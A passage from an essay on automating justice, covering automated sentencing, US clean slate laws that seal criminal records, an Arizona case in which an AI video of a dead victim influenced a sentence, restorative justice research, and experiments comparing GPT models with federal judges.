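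Politicians could quickly change an automated sentencing system. Thomsen thinks a well-designed one would sentence more justly than human judges do, and he rejects the common objections about privacy, transparency and bias. But he worries about penal populism, politicians' appeals to the public's uninformed wish for harsher punishment. He argues that it has driven sentences up for decades in some countries, while judges have used their discretion to soften the effect. A government under the same pressure would commission a harsh system, and no judges would be left to soften it. He concludes that such countries perhaps ought not to try automated sentencing, even though it would be desirable in principle.

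His argument applies most strongly to full delegation, in which raising a single number could lengthen every burglar's sentence overnight. Legislatures can already do something similar with mandatory minimum sentences, but they have to pass a law in public, whereas a change to a program's weights might attract as little notice as Virginia's three-point change to its cut-off. He also assumes that judges moderate sentences, but in two of the four Malaysian cases in the table, the judge was harsher than the program. Four cases are too few to show whether judges are generally harsher or milder, but a state that wants milder sentences cannot assume that judges' discretion will produce them.

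Defenders of a single system can reply that its faults are easier to find and fix than those of judges. An auditor could submit the same burglary a thousand times, changing only the offender's age or occupation, and see how the sentence changed. An auditor could not test judges this way because they would notice the repetition, and they may not know their own reasons. Rodger and colleagues chose a simple model so that they could list the phrases that lengthened or shortened its predictions, and "sexual" had one of the largest effects. If an audit finds a fault, programmers can correct it for every court at once, whereas retraining a judiciary takes years and may not work.

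This answer is strong when outsiders can run the tests. In Malaysia, the developer announced that it had removed race from the tool, but the Bar Council said lawyers had no guidelines when the Kuala Lumpur courts began using it. The version for Peninsular Malaysia also uses the offender's nationality and occupation, either of which might partly stand in for race. An auditor with access to the program could find out in an afternoon how many months each adds to the recommended sentence.

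## Automatic clearing of criminal records in the United States

Several American states have the closest thing now in use to automated forgiveness for a whole population. Under "clean slate" laws, a program searches a state's records for old cases that meet certain conditions, and the state hides those cases from the public without waiting for anyone to ask. This removes some of the consequences of a criminal record, and nobody has to consider the individual case. In Malaysia and China, by contrast, software recommends punishments, but a judge still considers each one.

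### From conviction to sealing in Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania passed the first of these laws in 2018 and has since widened it. Suppose a court there convicted a woman of a minor theft, a second-degree misdemeanour, in March 2018 and ordered her to repay the shop $150. How long she must wait for her record to be cleared depends on the type of offence. These are the main waiting periods in the statute as of January 2025, according to the legal information site FindLaw.

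| Record | Waiting period |
|---|---|
| Charge that did not lead to a conviction | None |
| Summary offence (the least serious kind) | 5 years |
| Second- or third-degree misdemeanour, or another punishable by up to two years in prison | 7 years without a new conviction |
| Less serious drug felony | 10 years without a new conviction |

In the last two rows, only a new conviction for an offence punishable by a year or more in prison counts. Anyone with a conviction must also have paid all restitution, the money that a court orders an offender to pay the victim. If the woman has repaid the shop and has no new conviction of that kind, she qualifies in March 2025. *Clean Slate 3.0 Frequently Asked Questions* (Community Legal Services of Philadelphia, 2024) explains that a 2023 amendment shortened her wait from the original ten years and made some felonies eligible. The burglar from the earlier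 example would never qualify, because burglary is a felony in Pennsylvania and the only felonies that can be cleared automatically are drug offences.

Once a month, the state's court administration sends the state police a list of convictions that have become eligible for sealing. The police check the list against their own database and have 30 days to report any record that does not match or does not qualify. The administration removes those records from the list, and the local court must then order the rest sealed. If the police report nothing, the order covers the whole list.

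Prosecutors play no part in this process. The statute does not require anyone to notify them, or to tell the woman that her record is now sealed. If she had petitioned a court instead, the district attorney would have had 30 days to object, according to Recording Law's *Pennsylvania Expungement Laws* (2026), an online guide that no lawyer had yet reviewed.

After the order, employers and landlords can no longer see the theft. Licensing and criminal justice agencies still can, according to the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Pennsylvania Record Relief*, so a judge who sentences her for another theft will know about the first.

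Pennsylvania sealed over 34 million cases involving nearly 47 million offences in roughly the first ten months of automatic sealing, according to the Administrative Office of Pennsylvania Courts' *Over 34 million cases sealed from public view* (2020). *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2024) gives a later total of nearly 40 million records for over 1.2 million people. That would be more than 30 records per person, so the two figures probably count different things. The Clean Slate Initiative's *Clean Slate Pennsylvania* gives a figure of more than 1.7 million people by 2025.

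Missouri passed a clean slate law in 2026, bringing the total to 14 states and the District of Columbia, according to the Clean Slate Initiative's *State Campaigns*. The Initiative campaigns for these laws and counts only those that meet its own criteria. *Clean Slate, Dirty Data* (Chien, 2025) counts every state that must suppress some eligible records automatically, which is around half of all states. Some states take years to put their laws into practice. Delaware approved its law in 2021 but didn't clear its first automated batch until June 2026. The batch covered more than 64,000 cases, and the state had a backlog of over a million, according to the Delaware Office of the Governor (2026).

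### Who benefits when nobody has to ask

People in many states could already petition a court to clear a record, but most never did. *Criminal Justice Record Clearing* (Greiner, Stubenberg and Danser, 2025) cites earlier work by Chien, which found that fewer than a fifth of eligible people in 14 states had used the procedure. *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (Prescott and Starr, 2020) found that 6.5 per cent of eligible people in Michigan obtained clearance within five years of qualifying.

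Those few had very low rates of later crime, which compared favourably with the general population's. Within a year, their wages were more than 22 per cent higher than their earlier wage trend would have predicted. Most of the gain came from unemployed people finding jobs and from people with very little work finding more.

Michigan has since automated the process for many convictions. A program called the Rules Engine scans the state police database every day, according to the City of Detroit's *Michigans Automatic Expungement Program Assessment* (2025). The website Every Child Thrives reports that between April 2023 and early 2026, the state used the program to clear nearly 1.5 million convictions belonging to more than 950,000 people, about 293,000 of whom now have no record. Later research makes it unlikely that clearance itself raised these people's wages by a fifth.

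Agan and colleagues linked court records from three states and one Texas county to federal tax records. They followed three groups of people whose records disappeared from background checks automatically. The first group had faced charges but no conviction, and federal law stops background-check companies from reporting such charges after seven years for most jobs. The second had convictions in Maryland, where a similar limit covers convictions too. The third had charges sealed under Pennsylvania's clean slate law. Employment did not rise on average in any of the three groups.

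The exception was work through online platforms such as ride-hailing apps. In the seven-year comparison, the share of people with any income from this work rose from about 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. Platform companies often check criminal records but not employment histories. Agan and colleagues infer that a record does much of its damage early, by leaving gaps in a person's work history that remain after the record is cleared.

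The Clean Slate Initiative, which funded the research, stressed in *New Research on the Labor Market Impacts of Clearing Non-Conviction Records* that the study concerned charges without convictions. That is true of the Pennsylvania comparison but not the Maryland one. The Pennsylvania comparison was also limited to people aged 18 to 25 and overlapped with the pandemic.

*Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions* (2023), by the same economists, helps to explain the Michigan result. California reduced some old felonies to misdemeanours at the offender's request and many more without a request. The paper found employment gains only among people who had probably asked. Telling some of the others about the reduction had no effect on their employment. People who ask may already be looking for work, or be better placed to find it. Automatic clearing reaches everyone else, but it seems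 to come too late to improve their job prospects. It may still help them to rent a home, which tax records would not show.

Hiding criminal records could also hurt people who never had one. Greiner and colleagues cite research that found job opportunities fell for young black men under laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records early in hiring. Sceptics fear that clean slate laws will have the same effect if employers who cannot check a record guess from race instead.

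### Who decides what to clear

In a clean slate program, legislators decide which offences the public should no longer see and after how long, and software finds the records that fit without making any moral judgement of its own. In Rawls's terms, legislators still make the rule, and the software applies it in place of a judge. Pennsylvania's judges still issue the orders, but they have no discretion under the statute.

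The legislators' choices have large effects. When sealing began, Pennsylvania excluded people who owed court fines or fees. Agan and colleagues estimate that the state sealed 57 per cent of the nearly 7.5 million charges in their data that had ended without a conviction, and left the rest, more than three million, public because of those debts. The legislature dropped the condition in October 2020, and the state sealed the remaining cases late the following year.

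Michigan's clean slate laws clear convictions but not arrests or charges that did not lead to a conviction, according to Safe & Just Michigan's *Clean Slate Turns Five* (2026). Someone convicted of theft can therefore end up with a clear record while someone whose theft charge the prosecutor dropped does not. Brookings' *Clean slate laws boost the economy and public safety* reports that most states also exclude some crimes altogether, including sex crimes, felony domestic violence, human trafficking and child abuse, so the software will never select those convictions, however well the person behaves afterward.

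Programmers do make some smaller choices. In four Pennsylvania counties, Greiner and colleagues found about 200,000 charges that qualified for sealing but were still public online more than two years after sealing began, probably because the electronic files lacked information the program needed, sometimes even the outcome of the case. Someone has to decide what a program does when information is missing, and in these cases the record stayed public. Greiner and colleagues also suspect that complex eligibility rules caused mistakes. In Michigan, the way the Rules Engine treats people with later arrests and charges has created further difficulties.

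According to the Unified Judicial System of Pennsylvania's *Clean Slate, Expungement, and Limited Access*, a person whose record the state's program misses can petition a court. She must first find out that it was missed. In Michigan, a court can reinstate a conviction that that state's program cleared by mistake. These mistakes are easier to correct than mistakes in sentencing, because nobody can give back a year in prison. They are also easier to identify, because anyone can compare the result with the statute.

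### Remorse and the victim

The Exponent's *Jackson County officials vexed by Clean Slate law* reports that under Michigan's petition system, applicants were rigorously vetted, victims of some crimes had a say, and the court could refuse. When automatic clearing began, the state sent Jackson County officials a list of 96,500 eligible convictions, too many for any court to have heard from the victims.

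Suppose two men stole from the same shop eight years ago. One has apologised to the owner and never stolen again. The other boasts about the theft and has stolen several times since without getting caught. Both have paid restitution and neither has a new conviction, so a program like Pennsylvania's would clear both.

A judge hearing their petitions might have told the two men apart, but she might also have mistaken eloquence for remorse, and the man with the better lawyer would have had an advantage. Automatic clearing treats both men alike, however well they can display remorse, and spares them from having to display it to a stranger.

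Pennsylvania's rule does not treat rich and poor alike, because unpaid restitution keeps a record public, and Greiner and colleagues found few exemptions for people who cannot pay. But the restitution requirement is the only part of the rule that concerns the victim. Dropping it would help poor offenders partly at their victims' expense.

### Forgiveness, mercy or an end to punishment

Automatic clearing is not forgiveness in the sense of giving up resentment, since the victim may still be angry. Many of the cleared cases ended without a conviction, so no court had established that there was anything to forgive.

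Automatic clearing fits better with the idea of forgiveness as cancelling a debt. If a crime wrongs the whole political community, as Duff argues, the community may have its own claim to give up, and elected legislators have some standing to do that on its behalf. But sealing a record gives up rather little, since the police and courts keep the record and may use it later. Greiner and colleagues say that sealing only hides information, whereas a pardon adds an official statement of forgiveness or irrelevance.

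A state that meant to forgive someone would presumably tell her, but Michigan does not formally notify people when it clears their records. One woman learned at an expungement fair that the state had already cleared hers, and said, "I feel like a rebirth." She might otherwise never have heard the news.

Nor is it mercy, as a governor's pardon can be, because nobody involved in automatic clearing need know that the person exists.

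Sealing a record does not quite end a punishment either, because the woman who stole from the shop finished her sentence years before the state sealed her record. Employers who turned her down were not punishing her on the state's behalf, although they used a record that the state had published. A retributivist can still welcome sealing, because if her sentence was all that the theft deserved, years of lost work are too much. But that argument would support sealing the record as soon as she had served her sentence.

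Clean slate laws put a time limit on some of the after-effects of punishment, and the seven-year wait makes more sense as a precaution against reoffending than as something people with records deserve. In Agan and colleagues' Texas data, a recent record strongly predicted another offence, but six years after their last offence, people with records were no more likely to offend than a random member of the population. When Delaware cleared its first batch of records, the state's governor said that the goal of criminal justice was to change how people behave and not to punish them, CoastTV reported.

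### If an AI system chose the rules

A legislature could go further and instruct an AI system to clear each record once the person is no more likely to offend than average, leaving the system to calculate the wait. Legislators would still choose the principle, but the system or its makers would have to settle questions that Virginia's sentencing commission faced, such as what counts as reoffending and whether youth should count against someone. If it did, a woman of 25 might wait longer than a woman of 50 to have the same theft cleared.

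Letting the system decide which wrongs a society should stop holding against people would be fundamentally different from having it apply a statute. Suppose it cleared burglaries after four years and never cleared fraud. Nobody could call that an error like Pennsylvania's 200,000 missed charges, because there would be no statute to compare it with. People could only disagree with it, as they do with legislation, but they could not vote the system out. The same objection would apply to a committee of unelected officials who invented their own criteria.

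Michigan's treatment of dropped charges is good evidence for the objection that legislators choose badly. An AI system could help by searching the statute for such anomalies, even without the power to change the rule. Safe & Just Michigan has identified this anomaly and wants the legislature to correct it.

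## An AI video of a dead victim forgiving his killer in Arizona

Pennsylvania's program seals the record of a theft without consulting the shopkeeper. In Arizona, a dead man's family used AI to present his apparent views to the judge who was about to sentence his killer for manslaughter. The judge watched a likeness of the victim speak about forgiveness. An appeals court has since thrown out the sentence.

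### The killing and the video

In November 2021, drivers Gabriel Horcasitas and Christopher Pelkey confronted each other at a stoplight in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. Pelkey, who was 37 and unarmed, got out of his truck and walked towards Horcasitas's vehicle, and Horcasitas shot him dead, according to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*. A first jury found Horcasitas guilty, but the verdicts were thrown out because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury rejected Horcasitas's claim of self-defence and convicted him of manslaughter.

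Before sentencing, American courts hear victim impact statements, in which victims or their families describe the harm a crime did. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, struggled to write hers and decided to write what she thought her brother would have said. The family created his likeness from photographs, videos and recordings of his voice. Wales told the family's lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, about the video only the night before the hearing. OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025) reports that Gattuso hesitated because she had never heard of anyone doing this in an Arizona court, but she changed her mind after watching it.

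At the hearing on 1 May 2025, nine relatives and friends spoke about how Pelkey's death had devastated them. Wales then played the video, which mixed the AI likeness with real footage of him. The script described the figure as a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI", but also called the video a true representation of who he was. The figure then told Horcasitas, "In another life, we probably could have been friends," and "I believe in forgiveness, and a God who forgives."

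Strictly, a man can believe in forgiveness without having forgiven the person in front of him. The judge did not draw that distinction.

### The sentence

The judge, Todd Lang, said "I loved that AI" and called Pelkey's forgiveness obvious and genuine. He said it reflected the character he had heard about that day. He also told the family they had demanded the maximum sentence but had let Pelkey "speak from his heart as you saw it", according to PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025). Lang added that he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for the maximum. He then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter.

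This was both the maximum sentence Lang could impose and the presumptive one, meaning the term a judge starts from when nothing makes the crime more or less serious than usual, though news reports disagree about which it was. *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the fullest published account of the appeals court's opinion, explains that prosecutors had alleged no aggravating factors, so Lang could not go above the presumptive term. It also says that prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven, while an ABC News report carried by WOKV, a Florida radio station, gives the prosecutors' figure as nine and a half. By either figure, Lang imposed a longer sentence than prosecutors had requested, and he said so from the bench.

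He did so only for the manslaughter charge, though. Horcasitas also received more than two years for endangerment because one of his shots had hit another vehicle. Prosecutors wanted him to serve the two terms consecutively, but Lang let him serve them at the same time. Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* reports that Jason Lamm, the defence lawyer at sentencing, pointed out that his client would therefore spend less time in prison than the State had requested.

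### Why the appeals court vacated the sentence

On 30 September 2026, three judges of the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but vacated the manslaughter sentence and ordered resentencing. No Arizona court had previously ruled on an AI-generated depiction of a victim at sentencing. Lamm had not objected to the video, so the judges could intervene only for what Arizona law calls fundamental error, which is harder to prove than an ordinary error.

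Families have wide freedom in what they tell a sentencing judge, but the hearing must satisfy due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Horcasitas's lawyer on appeal, Kristen Reller, argued that Lang had violated due process by relying on the video. She said that the video did not disclose who had written the words and that nobody had produced evidence that they matched Pelkey's views. She also argued that the lifelike figure gave the words an authority they would have lacked if a relative had read them aloud, and that Horcasitas had no meaningful chance to rebut them.

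The judges agreed that the video was unreliable. They compared it with photographs of a victim's grave, which the Arizona Supreme Court had considered in a 2013 case. They reasoned that a photograph records something that existed, whereas the AI video showed Pelkey's thoughts as his sister had imagined them. The real footage of Pelkey was permissible because, like a photograph, it recorded something that existed.

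The judges objected mainly to the way the video attributed those thoughts to Pelkey. If Wales had told the court that her brother would have forgiven Horcasitas, everyone would have understood this as her opinion. A figure with her brother's face and voice, in the judges' words, "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed and what Pelkey himself thought. The video included a disclosure that it was made with AI, but its script also presented the figure as representing the real Pelkey. The judges held that no disclaimer could cure that error.

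This distinction is sound, and Lang's remarks support it. He knew the video was made with AI and expressed the forgiveness Pelkey's family believed he would have offered, yet he still called that forgiveness genuine. Neither Lang nor Lamm could question Pelkey, but if Wales had spoken for herself, Lang could have asked why she thought her brother would forgive his killer, and Lamm could have suggested that grief or faith had shaped her answer.

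The judges acknowledged that the record did not show exactly how the video affected the sentence. But they found "no question it played a role" and concluded that it made the sentencing fundamentally unfair.

### The case for the video

The State argued that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother and it reflected what she believed he would have said. The video was also consistent with something Pelkey had written, which his brother read out in court. This was the State's best evidence of Pelkey's outlook, but he wrote it before he was shot, so it could not include his view of the man who shot him. According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the State and the family also argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales and was no different from other videos that courts watch at sentencing.

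Arizona law lets victims submit recorded statements. The family's lawyers said that it does not require victims to show anyone a statement beforehand, that nothing in the video was inflammatory, and that Lang had already heard a great deal about Pelkey. Prosecutors denied that Lang had considered the video when he chose the sentence.

Libertarian Guide's *Should a Killer’s Victim Be Able to “Speak” at a Sentencing* argues more broadly for allowing such statements, because one purpose of a victim impact statement is to remind the judge that the dead person was a unique human being, and an AI-generated likeness extends what families already do with older technology. This argument works better for a likeness that shows how someone looked or laughed than for invented speech, since a family slideshow doesn't attribute new opinions to the dead person.

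Wales says her only goal was to humanise her brother. KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* quotes her reply to the complaint that the video was too emotional: "good. That was the point." She also told the technology site 404 Media that she had meant to sway the judge, as most people who address a sentencing judge hope to do. She thinks the ruling protects a convicted man's rights better than a victim's. She said Lang had spoken for about half an hour and mentioned the video only once, but the remarks quoted in the opinion refer to it several times.

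Prosecutors are appealing to the Arizona Supreme Court, KJZZ reports. If Horcasitas faces a new sentencing hearing, Wales is prepared to read the same words herself. "Chris's sentiment does not change. The delivery method will," she told 404 Media. The appeals court's reasoning suggests this would be acceptable, as long as she makes clear whose words they are.

### Did forgiveness lengthen the sentence?

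Horcasitas had to argue that a message of forgiveness had harmed him, though defendants usually hope a victim's forgiveness will help them. The manslaughter sentence that followed the message was longer than the State had sought.

Lang linked the forgiveness to Pelkey's good character, so the video may have done harm by making his death seem a greater loss and the killing therefore worse. A judge who sentences people according to what they deserve should not reason this way, because killing a forgiving man is no worse than killing a resentful one, and Horcasitas could not have known which kind of man Pelkey was.

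But the video may equally have helped the killer. Perhaps Lang let the two sentences run at the same time because he had just heard the victim in the video decline to ask for the maximum. Or the video may have made no difference, because the family had demanded the maximum in person. CBS News also reported that friends and relatives had sent Lang nearly 50 letters that echoed the video's message. Nobody can rerun the hearing without the video to find out, but researchers can make that kind of comparison when the judge is a language model.

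The ruling is therefore more convincing about the video's reliability than about its effect. A court can reasonably order a new hearing because a judge relied on invented evidence, even if nobody can tell whether that evidence made the sentence longer or shorter. Ordering one doesn't establish that Horcasitas would have received nine years without the video.

### Who could have forgiven Horcasitas?

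If the video had contained the words "I forgive you", whether that counted as Pelkey forgiving his killer would depend on who has the standing to forgive.

The strictest view is that only the victim has the right to forgive. In *The Sunflower*, Simon Wiesenthal, who survived the Nazi camps and later hunted war criminals, recalls a dying SS man confessing to him that he had helped murder a house full of Jews. The man wanted a Jew to forgive him. Wiesenthal, then a prisoner, left without answering. Another prisoner later told him he had been right, because the dead had not authorised him to forgive in their name.

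On this view, most killings can't be forgiven, because the only person who could forgive them is dead. But a victim can forgive in advance. Christian de Chergé, the prior of a monastery in Algeria, feared that extremists would murder him and wrote a letter forgiving whoever did it. His family opened it after his death in 1996. If he had asked for an AI likeness to read the letter aloud, it would only have delivered his own forgiveness.

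Pelkey left no such letter. A much better model, trained on everything he ever wrote, might have predicted with 95 per cent confidence that he would forgive Horcasitas, and the prediction might have been right. But that he would have forgiven Horcasitas doesn't mean that he did, just as you don't have a friend's permission to take his car merely because he would have given it if you had asked.

Even if forgiving means cancelling a debt, a machine would still need authority from the person the killer owed. An executor can waive money owed to a dead man's estate because a will or a court gave her that power, and being close to him would not be enough without it.

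Other philosophers allow more people to forgive. "Forgiveness: The Victim's Prerogative", a 2002 article by Trudy Govier and Wilhelm Verwoerd, counts people who suffer because someone has wronged a person they love as secondary victims. On this view, Wales can forgive Horcasitas, but only for the harm he did to her by killing her brother. Ivan Karamazov makes the same distinction in Dostoevsky's novel when he says that a mother may forgive her child's torturer for her own suffering but not for the child's. An AI system has lost nobody, so it has nothing of its own to forgive. It could help Wales write or record her forgiveness, if she felt any, but the message should come from her.

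Some would go further and let a close relative forgive on behalf of the dead. This view best supports the Arizona video, because Wales's closeness to her brother would give her the standing to forgive, and the software would only be her way of expressing it. But relatives can disagree. If a brother had used the same photographs to make a second video in which Pelkey refused to forgive, Lang could have chosen between the two only by asking which sibling knew Pelkey better. He would then have been weighing the siblings' opinions, which he could have done without either video.

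Govier and Verwoerd treat the wider community as a third group of victims. Elected officials could in principle authorise an AI system to give up the community's own claim against Horcasitas, and so forgive him on Arizona's behalf. But the system would have no more right than the governor to forgive him for Pelkey.

The problem would grow if a state offered every bereaved family such a video. Most families would probably start from the software's suggested script. If the company had designed the software to be gentle, judges across the state would repeatedly hear murder victims forgive their killers, in line with the company's idea of a good victim. A harsher default would make the victims sound vengeful. Defence lawyers might also commission videos of their own.

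### Meeting the offender in person

Restorative justice is another way to bring forgiveness into a criminal case, and it needs people who can respond to each other. In a restorative conference, a trained facilitator runs a meeting like the one between the burglar and the owner of the ring, and relatives or friends of both usually attend.

*Restorative Justice Conferencing*, a 2013 review by the criminologists Heather Strang, Lawrence Sherman and colleagues, combined ten randomised trials of these meetings from Britain, Australia and the United States. The trials included 1,879 offenders who had agreed to take part, and the organisers chose at random which of them to assign to a conference. In some trials the conference replaced prosecution, and in others it was added to the usual court process.

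Over the next two years, offenders assigned to a conference had fewer new arrests or convictions than the others. The average difference was small, about 0.16 of a standard deviation. But in the seven British trials, the estimated savings from prevented crime were about four to eight times the cost of the conferences.

The effects on victims were more striking. Those assigned to a conference were more satisfied with how the authorities had handled their cases and more likely to receive an apology. In Canberra, Strang asked victims of violence whether they would harm the offender if they had the chance. Of those whose cases went to court, 45 per cent said yes, compared with 9 per cent of those assigned to a conference. In a London trial published by Caroline Angel and colleagues in 2014, conferences roughly halved the number of burglary and robbery victims with serious symptoms of post-traumatic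 stress.

These results have limits. Strang and Sherman ran most of the trials they reviewed. A 2013 review by Nuala Livingstone and colleagues of four trials, all with young offenders, found no clear effect on reoffending. People who refuse to meet might also respond differently from those who agree. Conferences can also make things worse for victims. In Canberra, Strang found that some were left angrier when the organisers promised them a meeting that never took place.

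The trials compared whole conferences with ordinary procedure, so they cannot show which part of the meeting is responsible for the results. An apology may matter because the victim can watch the offender's face and judge whether he means it. Victims can also ask questions that a trial rarely answers, such as why the offender chose their house and whether he will come back. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite emphasises the shame an offender feels in front of people whose opinion he values, as long as they condemn what he did and still treat him as someone who can rejoin them. An offender may also find it harder to break a promise to someone he has met than to ignore a judge's order.

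Most of these explanations depend on the two sides being able to respond to each other. If Horcasitas had apologised to the figure on the screen, Pelkey could not have accepted or rejected the apology. The friendly words in the recording would have been the same whether Horcasitas wept or laughed.

The video may still have done some good, since Wales told NPR that it helped with healing, but a family could get that benefit by watching such a video at home. A grieving sister's relief is a good reason to let her make one, but it gives a judge no information about what the killer deserves.

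Developers could build a likeness of Pelkey that responds to speech. Horcasitas could apologise to it, and it might produce a moving answer. But he would not have apologised to Pelkey, and the answer would depend on the software and whoever set it up. A restorative meeting after a killing has to involve the people the victim left behind. Texas has arranged meetings between bereaved relatives and killers since the 1990s, and in such a meeting Wales could hear from Horcasitas before deciding whether to forgive him for her own loss.

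## Language models tested as judges

Researchers can give a language model the same case repeatedly and change one detail at a time. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago Law School did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Judge AI* (2025) and with GPT-5 in 2026. Each time they used a case that American federal judges had already decided in an experiment. The models followed the law more closely than the judges did, but Posner and Saran doubt that this made the models better judges.

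### One appeal, two defendants

The first case is an appeal to the international tribunal that tried war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. A lower chamber has convicted a man of aiding and abetting war crimes. The tribunal's statute makes aiding and abetting a crime but doesn't define it, so the appeal depends on what the term means. In *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020), each judge had 55 minutes to read the agreed facts, both sides' arguments, the statute, the lower chamber's judgment and one precedent, an earlier appeal decision. The judge then affirmed or reversed the conviction and gave brief reasons.

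The researchers randomly varied the defendant's description and the precedent without telling the judges. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the past and wanted reconciliation or a hateful Serb nationalist. Neither description has any bearing on whether he committed the crime. The precedent was either a long decision that supported the conviction or one that, in passing, defined aiding and abetting narrowly enough to clear him. Comparing the four resulting versions of the case (a "2 × 2" design) shows how much each change mattered.

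*Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports an experiment with 32 federal judges in which the precedent made no detectable difference. The judges' rate of affirming the conviction was 45 percentage points higher for the nationalist than for the regretful man. Their written reasons dealt with precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's character. Law professors whom the researchers surveyed had expected the precedent to matter more.

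In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) compared 31 of these federal judges with 91 students from elite American law schools. Unlike the judges, the students followed the precedent and were little influenced by the defendant's character.

GPT-4o decided the appeal the way the students had. The precedent strongly affected its decisions, but the defendant's character did not. The technology site Tech.co reported that GPT-4o followed the law in over 90 per cent of cases, compared with 85 per cent for the students.

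The judges' indifference to precedent is partly excusable, because the decision that favoured the defendant was weak and the tribunal's own panels had disagreed about the definition. A conscientious judge might well have put the decision aside. The effect of the defendant's character is harder to excuse. The evidence for it came from about eight judges for each version of the case, but Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues found the effect again when they extended the experiment to 299 judges in seven countries.

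GPT-4o's result comes from running one model many times, which is like asking one judge many times, so it cannot show how other models would decide. The 2016 study and the real case behind the experiment were also public long before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so both may have been in its training data.

### Failed attempts to make GPT-4o less formal

In legal theory, a formalist judge decides by rules and precedent alone. Legal realists argue that actual judges also respond to fairness, consequences and the people in front of them. Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o judge less like a formalist and more like the judges realists describe.

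Posner and Saran's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Anthropic's model Claude drafted and they lightly edited, describes the attempts. In one, they asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule. In another, they explicitly told it to consider sympathy, and its response mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. In January 2025 they wrote that their prompts had met with "little success", and by October they had changed this to "no success".

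A model whose ruling is unaffected by sympathy may be following the law. But the model also predicted that a panel of judges would rule the same way, and the experiment with real judges suggests that this prediction was wrong. The law professors in the 2016 survey made much the same mistake.

Posner offered an explanation in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He said that models learn law largely from judicial opinions, which contain the "official story" of how judges decide. This fits the experiment well. If 32 judges can respond strongly to a man's character without any of them writing it down, a model trained only on what judges write will not learn that they do it.

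A few prompts to one model cannot establish the summary's stronger claim that the formalism is "deeply embedded" in the model's architecture. A developer could instead train a model on judges' past decisions, as Chiao proposed for sentencing, and the model might then learn the judges' response to character along with everything else in those decisions. Whether this is desirable depends on whether the judges were right to respond to character.

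Posner also warned in his lecture that nobody can be sure the reasons a model gives are what produced its decision. This is a serious objection to delegating punishment to a model, but it also applies to the human judges, whose written reasons left out the one factor known to have affected them.

### Which state's law governs a car accident

In the second case, a driver gives a friend a lift and crashes, and the injured friend sues for damages. The crash happens in one state, the two of them live in another, and the court is in a third. The judge has to decide which state's law governs the claim.

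Some American courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened, an old rule that leaves the judge little to decide. Others use a newer standard, which requires the judge to weigh each state's ties to the dispute and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to it. When both people are from the same state, that is normally their home state.

Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave the case to 61 federal judges. They varied whether the court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota, and whether the materials aroused sympathy for the injured friend or for the driver. They also varied whether the friends lived in Kansas and the accident happened in Nebraska, or the reverse. The choice between Kansas and Nebraska law mattered because one state's law seemed to cap the damages.

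Posner and Saran put the same case to GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). By their count, GPT-5 was right every time and the judges were right 52 per cent of the time, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*. Like Klerman and Spamann, they counted any departure from the law as an error, though they concede that under a standard, a judge who departs from the obvious reading may be using discretion that the standard gives her. GPT-5's perfect score therefore means that it always reached the answer the researchers took the law to require. Few people would dispute that answer under the place-of-accident rule, but it is more open to dispute under the standard.

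The judges may have been more consistent than their near-chance score of 52 per cent suggests. In a short account of the study, Spamann and Klerman (2023) report some bias towards the injured party, and say that judges who were supposed to apply the newer standard tended to follow the old rule. In an earlier version, Klerman and Spamann (2021) noted that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. If the cap applied in half the versions of the case, a judge who always avoided it would score 50 per cent. Some of the "errors" may therefore reflect a consistent preference for compensating injured people. Others were probably real mistakes, since Posner said in his lecture that the judges occasionally got the facts or the law wrong.

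Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that judges favoured whichever party the materials made more likeable. Of the two experiments, only the war crimes appeal supports the claim that feelings sway judges but not language models.

### What "correct" can mean

Judges have begun to consult language models about real cases. Posner cited surveys in which most federal judges said they used AI tools in some way. Appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, although the case did not depend on the answer.

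In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) object to using language models to interpret legal words. Supporters think a model trained on billions of everyday sentences can identify what a legal word ordinarily means, and so keep a judge's own values out of the decision. Pruss and Allen reply that somebody still makes choices that affect the answer, and that applying a legal word is partly a moral question. For example, whether a sign banning vehicles from a park covers a pushchair depends on what the ban is for as well as on how people use the word "vehicle". Even if a model could closely match the public's understanding of a word, they argue, that understanding would lack the democratic authority of a law.

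Their argument is aimed at the search for meaning rather than the experiments on judging, but it also applies to part of the car accident case. GPT-5 can be right about where the accident happened, because that is a fact, but which state has the most "significant" relationship to a dispute depends on what one thinks accident law is meant to achieve. Sentencing involves many questions of the second kind. A model could tell an English judge how her colleagues have applied the "interests of justice" exception to the guidelines, but she would still have to decide whether to send the burglar to prison.

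### Fallible judges or wise ones

The *Washington Post* columnist Jason Willick wrote that the war crimes results show either "the manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom".

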